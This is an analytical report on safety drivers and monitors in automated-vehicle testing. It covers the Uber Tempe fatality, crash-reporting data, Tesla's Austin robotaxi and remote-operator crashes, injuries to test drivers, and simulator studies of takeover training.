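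Of these remedies, only training does much to correct a faulty mental model. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which trained drivers made fewer mode errors than untrained ones. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) suggest that training for private drivers should focus on the driver's role and the fact that the system can fail, rather than on a long list of limitations that drivers won't remember. Paid operators can reasonably learn the list as well. They may need to, because 28% of the Swedish test-track drivers crashed even though they knew in general that their car was imperfect.

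Operators who are unsure whether they or the car is driving can also follow a simple rule, which is to brake and steer whatever the mode. This only works if those actions always give them control. In the Gothenburg study, braking switched off Level 2, but to leave Level 3 drivers had to hold down two buttons. They were told not to use the brake or steering wheel, for safety, because a hidden driver was at the controls. If the way to take control of a test vehicle depended on the mode, an operator would have to work out what the car was doing before they could stop it.

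## The Uber crash in Tempe and the question of who failed

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 being tested by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person killed in a crash with a fully automated test vehicle. The operator was looking down, away from the road. She had no reason to be confused about whether the automation was on. It had been driving for 19 minutes without a break, and pressing a pedal or turning the wheel would have switched it off at once.

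### The last six seconds

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor logs and cabin video. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
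|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as unknown and partly in the car's lane, plans to steer around her | Looking down |
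| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency, suppresses braking without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software kept misjudging Herzberg's path because its predictions depended on how it classified her. It used an object's past positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle, to predict where the object would go. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after tracking that person steadily as a pedestrian, and it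 never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

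Removing the delay alone would have helped little. With braking limited to that rate of build-up, 1.2 seconds of braking would have slowed the car to between 30 and 35 mph. The software had already lost far more time by taking 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency.

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so before the crash. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had recorded no input from her for about 19 minutes.

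### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on this road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), it needed 22 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. To avoid the crash, braking had to begin at least 1.1 seconds before impact, so an operator who took 1.5 seconds to respond had to notice the hazard at least 2.6 seconds before impact.

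The NTSB estimated that the operator had about a second less to respond than calculated here, apparently because it subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop. It still concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

That conclusion depends on when an attentive person would have noticed Herzberg. Investigators found that nothing blocked the view of her from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet away. They accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her then, because the car was still in a curve and drivers in curves seldom look outside their own lane. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, just after Herzberg entered the lane next to it.

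The Tempe police ran their own test four nights later. An officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle at the edge of the left-turn lane while a second officer drove towards the figure at 5 mph and could see it from 637 feet away. People spot a pedestrian much sooner when they expect one, so the police reduced this distance to 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green objects that the police tested the wrong position, since Herzberg had probably not reached the road when the car was 637 feet away. He applies similar reductions to the NTSB's 350 feet and gets between 1.0 and 1.25 seconds.

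| Basis of the estimate | When she became noticeable | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB, clear line of sight | 5.6 s before impact | 4.5 s |
| NTSB, car leaves the curve | 3.9 s | 2.8 s |
| Tempe police, after reductions | 2.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Car's forward camera | About 2 s | 0.9 s |
| Green | 1.0 to 1.25 s | 0.15 s at most |

Green's figure is almost certainly too low. The police reductions apply to the greatest distance at which a prepared observer can see someone, but 350 feet was only the distance at which the car's radar first detected her. Investigators found a clear view from there and did not claim that this was the greatest distance at which she could be seen. The camera footage is also a poor guide to visibility, because investigators who visited at the same hour found the street considerably brighter than it looks on the video.

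Green's better argument is that a pedestrian on a collision course stays at almost the same angle from the driver's line of sight until the last moment, so there is little sideways movement to catch the eye. An attentive operator would probably have noticed Herzberg soon after the car left the curve, but some careful drivers might have missed her until it was too late to stop.

People supervising automation may also respond more slowly than people driving. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which a vehicle approached from the left. Drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds and supervisors in about 2.4. Even with a 2.4-second response, an operator who noticed Herzberg as the car left the curve would have stopped a few metres short of her.

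Operators also had a reason to wait. According to the NTSB, Uber expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. If an operator had been watching Herzberg and expected the car to brake at 4 metres per second squared, its failure to brake would have become apparent only 2.5 seconds before impact. After a further 1.5 seconds to respond, the operator would have braked 1.0 seconds before impact, a tenth of a second too late to stop. But the car would have slowed to about 14 mph and Herzberg would have had another half-second to get clear, so watching the road could still have saved her life.

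### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

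Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 versions that varied Herzberg's speed and angle. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with the same car model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

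Automatic braking does not depend on an operator staying alert, so it would have worked even while the operator was looking at her phone. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. The problem could therefore have been solved before the crash, although the NTSB does not say how much work the solution took.

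### Three weeks of training and very little checking

The operator had completed Uber's training programme, which lasted at least three weeks. Trainees spent the first week on company policy and on driving the car manually. In the second, they practised on a closed course and public roads, and learned the software's limits and how to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The closed-course exercises used motorised dummies to teach them to watch for jaywalkers. After written and driving tests, they spent a third week on public roads with a mentor.

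Uber was training operators to handle jaywalking pedestrians like Herzberg, but its software was not designed to account for them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the automation was driving. The NTSB ruled out the Tempe operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

The operator's training included practice at spotting pedestrians, but that couldn't help while she was looking at a phone. The same training may have helped other operators brake for jaywalkers the software had missed. Such cases would not have led to an NTSB investigation, and we can't tell from a single fatal crash how common they were.

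When she started training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat, noting anything unusual on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator. It said that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to notice a hazard.

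Nobody can know whether a second person in the car would have seen Herzberg in time, but few people would watch television through a 39-minute drive with a colleague beside them. Although Waymo found that its specialists were bad at noticing and reporting each other's fatigue, a phone playing a show is much easier to notice than drowsiness.

Each Uber car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so the company could have found out what its operators were doing. Managers checked the video infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Without regular checks, it could not know how many other operators were using phones.

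Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. If she had behaved on earlier shifts as she did that night, a supervisor would probably have noticed by watching a few minutes of video from any of them.

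Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in doing so. Uber's drug-testing policy required a test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator to take one, although her supervisor arrived at the scene immediately. Drugs probably played no part, since a trained police officer examined her and found no grounds for testing. But the lapse suggests that the phone ban was not the only rule Uber enforced poorly.

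### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor assessment of risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to a weak safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

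Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two operators per car, limited each to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and made the software keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

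The camera and the second operator make it more likely that somebody is watching. The lower speed makes watching easier, because a car travelling at 25 mph needs to start braking only 0.6 seconds before impact. Uber made all these changes at about the same time, so even a good record afterwards could not show which mattered most.

Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced their new testing guidance, which asks for either a second operator or enhanced training above 25 mph. Arizona had not changed its rules when the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told a Senate committee that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

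### Misconduct or a badly designed job

The case for misconduct is straightforward. The operator knew that Uber banned phones, and she was streaming a show before the car reached a public road. She had not yet begun to watch the automation that night, so a decline in vigilance during the drive can't explain the streaming. The NTSB called her longest look away a clear example of deliberate distraction.

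The National Transportation Safety Board also called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the automation driving. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, pointed to those trips to explain her behaviour. He also criticised Uber for installing cameras but not monitoring them.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green thinks the NTSB contradicted itself. The board accepted that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation, and that Uber had given the operator this task without effective countermeasures, yet it named her failure as the probable cause and Uber's as contributing factors. Green suspects that investigators tend to blame whoever had the last chance to prevent a crash. He argues that if the NTSB used this test, it did so inconsistently, because Herzberg's crossing and the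 software's failure came just as late. He would rather ask who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death, and by that standard he considers Uber and Herzberg the major causes.

Green is right that "complacency" explains little on its own. Calling the safety driver complacent adds almost nothing to saying that she had stopped watching after more than 70 uneventful trips. But he goes too far in calling the idea circular, because reduced checking can be measured from video whether or not there is a crash.

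Green's argument is weaker where he says the operator expected the car to request a takeover, as a Level 3 car would. Uber had trained her to watch constantly and intervene without being asked. He also concludes that her looking away did not affect the outcome, although in the third part of the series he concedes that the odds of avoiding the crash would have been higher if she had watched the road. The stopping calculation supports the earlier statement.

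The two explanations are compatible. The operator chose to watch a show, and Herzberg probably died because of that choice. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, gave them a monotonous job, put only one in each car and rarely checked what they did. It should have expected some of them to pick up their phones, and it had already caught 18. Dismissing one operator would have removed one danger, but the replacement would have faced the same temptation with about the same chance of being caught.

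A single crash can't show how much of the distraction came from the person and how much from the job. To find out, researchers would need to know how often Uber's other operators looked away on the same route, and whether they looked away less often with two operators in the car. Uber's cameras could have supplied much of that information, but the NTSB analysed the gaze of only one operator on one trip.

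### The criminal case

The NTSB investigates to prevent crashes and does not assign blame. The police and prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. The police concluded that the crash was avoidable. In 2019, prosecutors said they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

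Green argues that prosecutors should not have charged Vasquez, because some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg and because prosecuting people for foreseeable errors does not make the public safer. The second argument is stronger for an operator whose mind wanders than for one who watches television, since the threat of prosecution can discourage a deliberate choice. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether an attentive operator would have stopped in time, or how much Uber's decisions reduced her share of the blame.

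## What road records show about operators on board

If operators prevent crashes, cars with an operator on board should crash less often than cars running the same software without one. Fleet records can rarely show this, because a crash leads to a public report, but when an operator brakes in time, the company usually records it only in its own log.

### What companies have to report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, companies give the highest level of automation in use at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until its end. A crash that the operator tried but failed to prevent therefore counts even if the operator had switched the automation off in those 30 seconds. California's earlier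 rules also required companies that tested with operators to list their disengagements and report the miles their cars had driven each year.

| | Federal crash reports | California disengagement reports |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover that prevented a crash | Left out | Included, if the company considered it safety-related |
| Near miss without a takeover | Left out | Left out |
| Miles with an operator on board | Left out | Included, for California only |
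| What would have happened without the operator | Left out | Left out |

NHTSA warns that the number of crash reports is "not a meaningful safety metric", partly because several companies may have to report the same crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study of Level 4 vehicles, reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents. In about a quarter of those incidents, the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the researchers did not consider the event a crash.

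Disengagement reports include rescues, but they mix them with interventions that turned out to be unnecessary. Cautious operators raise the count, and employers can lower it by telling operators to wait longer before intervening. A company's disengagements can therefore fall because its software has improved, because it has chosen easier routes, or because its operators have become more willing to let the car continue driving.

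A company can separate necessary takeovers from needless ones by simulating what the car would have done if the operator had not stepped in. Waymo published simulations of this kind in 2020, covering about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. It counted 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and its simulations predicted another 29 without the operator, or about one prevented contact per 210,000 miles. This is direct evidence that operators prevent collisions, although Waymo was modelling its own product and had to guess how other road users would have reacted. The counts don't show what share of preventable collisions operators failed to prevent, because in several of the 18 actual contacts another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which the operator may have been unable to avoid.

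Operators' own accounts of a takeover may also be unreliable. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, staged disengagements for 40 ordinary drivers in a simulator. The car warned them to take over, and they had to stay in their lane through an S-shaped curve. They unintentionally left the lane in 69% of cases, yet all but one described the takeover as successful. Most began by steering and accelerating, but about a third of these drivers later remembered braking.

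In that experiment, the average maximum drift from the centre of the lane was 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. If a car has a little under 3 feet to spare on each side, as in the earlier example, the average driver at the higher speed would have drifted more than 3 feet into the next lane. Drivers older than 55 did best, and those who had spent longer with the automation on did not do measurably worse. The experiment had 40 participants, so the results are preliminary, but they suggest that a company should check a takeover against the car's own data before recording it as uneventful.

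### Tesla's monitors in Austin

The early crashes of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin are few enough to examine one by one. Tesla reported 14 in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and the total had reached 17 by May 2026. Tesla kept every crash description confidential until that month, so critics and supporters could only guess what had happened.

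In February, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) called a 17 mph collision with a fixed object perhaps the most damning of the recent crashes. According to Tesla's later description, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, which then touched the kerb as the car pulled over.

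All 17 cars had a safety monitor on board. Tesla wrote the descriptions, which are only a few sentences each, so sorting them by whether the monitor could have helped involves some judgement.

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | Could the monitor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping | 7 | 0 to 2 mph | Very unlikely |
| A dog or a reversing car moved into its path | 2 | 27 and 6 mph | Possibly, by braking earlier |
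| It touched a kerb after a puncture | 1 | 17 mph | Probably not |
| The software drove into something stationary | 5 | 1 to 18 mph | Probably |
| A remote operator drove into something stationary | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | Probably, if the monitor's controls still worked |

The five stationary objects hit under software control were a metal chain at a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, a wooden pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. At 6 mph, the speed at which the car hit the chain, hard braking stops it in about half a metre, so stopping distance mattered little. But the operator has to see the chain, or judge whether a wing mirror will clear a truck, and an operator who has watched the car get through many tight gaps has reason to expect it to get through this one too.

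All five of these crashes happened after Tesla began moving monitors behind the wheel in September 2025. If those monitors were in the driver's seat, they had a brake pedal and still did not stop the car in time. But published accounts disagree about where monitors were sitting. For the two remote-driving crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts them behind the wheel, while *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seat. The passenger seat is more likely for the July crash, because monitors sat there during the first two months. NHTSA's form doesn't show which seat a monitor was in, because it uses the same "in-vehicle" code for a monitor with full controls and one with only a stop button.

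At most, then, monitors missed about nine chances to prevent a crash. To calculate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many times they succeeded. For the seven crashes in the last two rows of the table, the crash reports would be the same whether monitors had also made 63 successful rescues, a failure rate of one in ten, or 6,993, a rate of one in a thousand.

### Remote drivers

In the July crash, the car had stopped at the side of a street and would not go on. The monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a barricade at a construction site. Either monitor could have moved the car without help from the driver's seat, but both were in the passenger seat and had to hand control to someone who saw the street only through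 cameras.

Tesla told lawmakers that its remote operators can drive cars only below 10 mph, according to Samaa TV. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that Tesla had disclosed five crashes under remote control by the September 2026 data release. The last three involved a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, all at 2 mph or less. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff advise the software but have not driven its cars on the road. The company has a tool for moving a stuck car at up to 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

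The crash database contains only crashes, so every remote intervention in it ended in a collision, as Arena EV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report* remarks. Tesla doesn't disclose how many times remote operators have moved a car safely, so nobody outside the company can say whether five crashes is a lot.

The Houston crash was the first that Tesla coded as having a remote operator, according to Arena EV. A researcher who sorted the earlier reports by that code would have missed the two crashes in Austin. The code covers both steering a car remotely and giving it advice, and IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to separate the two.

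### A shuttle attendant who could stop but not reverse

The Austin table lists collisions with a stationary Tesla as nearly impossible for a monitor to prevent. A collision in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017 shows that whether a monitor can prevent such a collision can depend on the controls. An automated shuttle carrying passengers and an attendant approached a lorry reversing into an alley. The shuttle slowed, the attendant pressed the emergency stop button, and the shuttle stopped a few metres short of the lorry. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to leave him enough room and kept reversing until his front wheel hit it, but nobody was hurt.

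The only thing the attendant could do quickly was stop the shuttle. The hand-held controller that could have moved it out of the way was in a closed compartment. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the lorry driver and listed the attendant's inability to take manual control in an emergency as a contributing factor.

In a federal crash report, this collision would look much like one in which an SUV rolls into the back of a Tesla stopped at a red light. But the attendant could see the lorry coming and, with the controller in hand, might have had time to back away. The person monitoring the Tesla would have had to notice the SUV behind them and then find somewhere safe to go.

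### Why comparisons with human drivers are disputed

Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, dividing about 800,000 paid miles by the 14 crashes known in February. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, and Gioino both reported the estimate. Gioino compared it with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which makes the robotaxis' rate four times as high. Their rate is nearly nine times as high as the one crash per 500,000 miles that Gioino attributes to NHTSA.

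Both the mileage and the crash count are doubtful. The mileage is partly a projection, since Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November. It also appears to leave out driving without a passenger, though at least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger on board. If the cars had covered another 400,000 miles on the way to pick people up, the rate would be one crash per 86,000 miles. The count of 14 was also slightly too low, because it left out the January barricade crash. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) lists that crash with a later report number than the others from that month.

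A larger problem is that people rarely report minor crashes, such as a scraped mirror, to the police. Teoh and colleagues studied 736 Level 4 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would be reportable, or one per 265,000 miles. Human drivers in the study's four cities had a police-reported crash about every 246,000 miles.

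| Tesla crashes counted | Miles per crash | Human figure used | Tesla's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 57,000 | 500,000 | Nearly 9 times as high |
| All 14 | 57,000 | 229,000 | 4 times as high |
| About 3 that people might report | 265,000 | 246,000 | About the same |

The last row is only a rough guess. NHTSA tightened its reporting thresholds days before the Austin service began, so more than 22% of Tesla's reports may be serious enough to count. With three crashes, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from one per 90,000 miles to one per 1.3 million miles.

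Leaving out the crashes that other drivers caused, as some defenders of Tesla prefer, would be fair only if the human figure left them out too, since human drivers also get hit from behind at red lights.

Even a fair comparison would measure the software and the safety driver together, so the crash rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

### What crashes without a monitor can show

The obvious way to measure a safety driver's contribution is to compare cars with and without one. Waymo's records come closest to allowing this comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of the company's 89 potentially police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 involved driverless cars, and the other 25 involved supervised cars. The driverless cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

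Waymo's published mileage does not include a matching total for the other 25 crashes. Their rate would be the same if the supervised cars had driven about 20 million miles, and higher if the cars had driven less. A higher rate would not prove that operators are useless or harmful, because companies tend to put operators in the cars that need them most, such as those with new software or in a new city.

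Crashes involving Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, show why comparing cars with and without operators on board can be misleading. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes four crashes in the Austin service, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. The other four involved prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers, and two of them caused injuries. But the test drivers also drove on highways, where one car crashed at 53 mph, and the Austin group was not entirely driverless, since one of its four crashes involved a car with a safety monitor on board.

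Tesla also says that nobody was injured in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. At the injury-crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers in Austin, that distance would produce about four injury crashes, so luck is unlikely to explain the absence of injuries. Low speeds and restricted routes could explain much of it, and so could the absence of safety monitors. The two people hurt in the 17 earlier Austin crashes were both monitors, so removing them would have improved the injury record even if the cars had crashed just as often.

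### Injuries to the operators themselves

Operators can also get hurt without a collision. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) recounts a late August 2026 TechCrunch investigation that used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. The investigation found that sudden braking or swerving caused at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, in 2024 and 2025. Whiplash and sprains were typical.

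Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver took 175 days off work after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. Another had his hand near the steering wheel when the car unexpectedly reversed, and the wheel caught his hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Operators who keep their hands close to the wheel can take over faster, but they are also more exposed to this kind of injury.

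Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that were not there. Uber had tried to prevent this kind of false alarm with the one-second braking delay in its Tempe car. Software that brakes more readily may protect pedestrians but put the person in the seat at more risk. The braking for the children may well have been the right decision.

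The injury count is probably too low. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that the data are incomplete, largely because OSHA requires only limited reporting. The published accounts also don't give test drivers' hours or mileage. Without those figures, 24 injuries aren't enough to tell whether the job is more dangerous than driving a taxi, or whether one company's cars are rougher than the other's.

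## What training changes in experiments

Researchers can test training by teaching different things to different groups of drivers and then putting them all through the same takeovers. This is more direct than using road records, which can't show whether training helps because they don't show how often operators fail to take over when they need to. Most of these experiments use ordinary drivers in simulators, and most of the drivers get a warning before they have to take over.

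Training can aim at four things, each of which should help with different steps of a takeover.

| Target | What people learn | Steps it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of limits | Where the automation is likely to fail | Understanding that the car won't respond |
| Takeover skill | How to take the controls, through practice | Acting, and stabilising the car afterwards |
| Scanning routine | Where to look, and in what order | Noticing the hazard, and deciding whether there is room to steer around it |
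| Trust | How far to rely on the car, and who is responsible | Continuing to check, and deciding to act instead of waiting |

Real courses, such as Uber's, mix these.

### Knowing where the system fails

Teaching people a system's limits reliably improves their scores on a test about those limits, but it is much less clear that it improves what they do in the car. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments at Pennsylvania State University, each with 60 drivers.

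In the first experiment, everyone watched a video about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and a partial automation system modelled on Hyundai's. One group of 20 got only the video. Another also learned about overtrust, distraction and common false assumptions. The third took a quiz beforehand, saw the correct answers and talked through their mistakes with the experimenter. The second experiment compared video lessons to lessons in a real car, and compared watching a demonstration to practising.

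Afterwards the drivers used the same kinds of system in a simulator, in conditions where such systems are unreliable. In the first experiment these conditions included fog, a dark tunnel and faded lane lines, and the drivers had to switch the system off when they thought it had reached its limits. Every kind of training had raised their knowledge, but none led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the system off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but there was no consistent pattern.

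This null result can't show that training as a whole is useless, because all the drivers had some training before they entered the simulator and the experiments only compared one kind with another. In the first experiment, the simulated systems also kept working perfectly in the fog and the tunnel, so a driver who left the lane keeping on and watched it closely would have been safe. This would still have counted as a wrong decision.

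The largest gains in knowledge may also overstate what drivers learned. They came in the group that had seen the correct quiz answers, and the final test repeated the quiz questions, so some of those drivers may have remembered the answers.

Still, the drivers who knew most didn't decide any better, which agrees with earlier work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. They also cite Singer and Jenness (2020), who found that people used adaptive cruise control better after instruction in the car than after reading a manual or watching a video.

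Knowing the automation's limits can also prevent some takeovers, if it stops people from switching the automation on in conditions it can't handle. Merriman, Revell and Plant designed training on when to switch it on and tested the training in a simulator. Test operators need the same knowledge, since their software may be approved only for certain streets or weather.

### Practising the takeover

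Wang, Wang and colleagues compared three courses for new drivers in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, the most detailed trial of takeover practice. They recruited 48 people in China who had recently got their licences and had never used driver assistance, and divided them into three groups of 16.

The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. A second group also had lessons in knowledge and attitude, in which they discussed recent crashes and learned what a Level 3 car can't do, how a demanding task delays a takeover, and what their legal liability is under Chinese law. The third group had all of this plus practice, a combination the researchers call KAP ("knowledge, attitude, practice"). This group learned to drop the other task and scan the road, then take control, then watch the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. They rehearsed this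 four times in the simulator, with feedback on their speed and accuracy each time.

The test came straight after the training. Drivers did sums or a memory task on a screen until a voice told them to take over, either 6 or 10 seconds before they reached road works or fog. Each driver took over four times.

Both trained groups took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group. In the earlier example of a stopped car, where the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, it covers about 25 metres in 0.8 seconds, which is more than a quarter of the 2.9-second time budget. The trained group that never practised was just as fast as the one that did, so practice added nothing to the gain.

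Practice seems to have helped more with handling. The KAP drivers stayed an average of 11 centimetres closer to the lane centre than the baseline group, a useful but modest gain in a lane with 85 centimetres to spare on each side. They also rated the takeovers 2.4 points less demanding on a 20-point scale. The evidence on lane position is thin, because the KAP drivers did not differ significantly from the group without practice.

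Where participants were looking before the request can also explain much of the faster response. During that time, the group without practice spent about 15 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the baseline group did, and the KAP group about 23 points less, so both were more likely to be looking at the road already when the voice request came. Safety operators are supposed to watch the road all the time, so those who do would gain less than 0.8 seconds from the same course.

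Unlike Wang and colleagues, Yao (2021) tested whether the gains last, in *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a dissertation at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Yao taught a three-step routine in which drivers told themselves to calm down, checked the traffic carefully, and then took over safely and smoothly.

The 45 participants formed three equal groups. One had a training session on each of three consecutive days, one had all three sessions on the last of those days, and one had no training. All participants took the same simulator test before the training, on its final day and a week later. They played Tetris until a beep signaled them to take over. Training and testing used different scenarios, although a broken-down car appeared in both.

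Both training schedules made drivers turn the wheel less sharply after taking over and keep the car slightly steadier in its lane. Because the untrained group took the same test three times, Yao could separate the effect of training from that of getting used to the simulator. Drivers generally maintained their performance for the week, but an operator may work for months between emergencies.

Yao also tried a remedy that needs no training. The simulated car began to brake gently, at about 1.1 metres per second squared, as soon as it issued a takeover request. Drivers did not respond any sooner, but they had more time left before the hazard when they responded. This works for everyone from the first day, but only when the car detects that the driver needs to take over.

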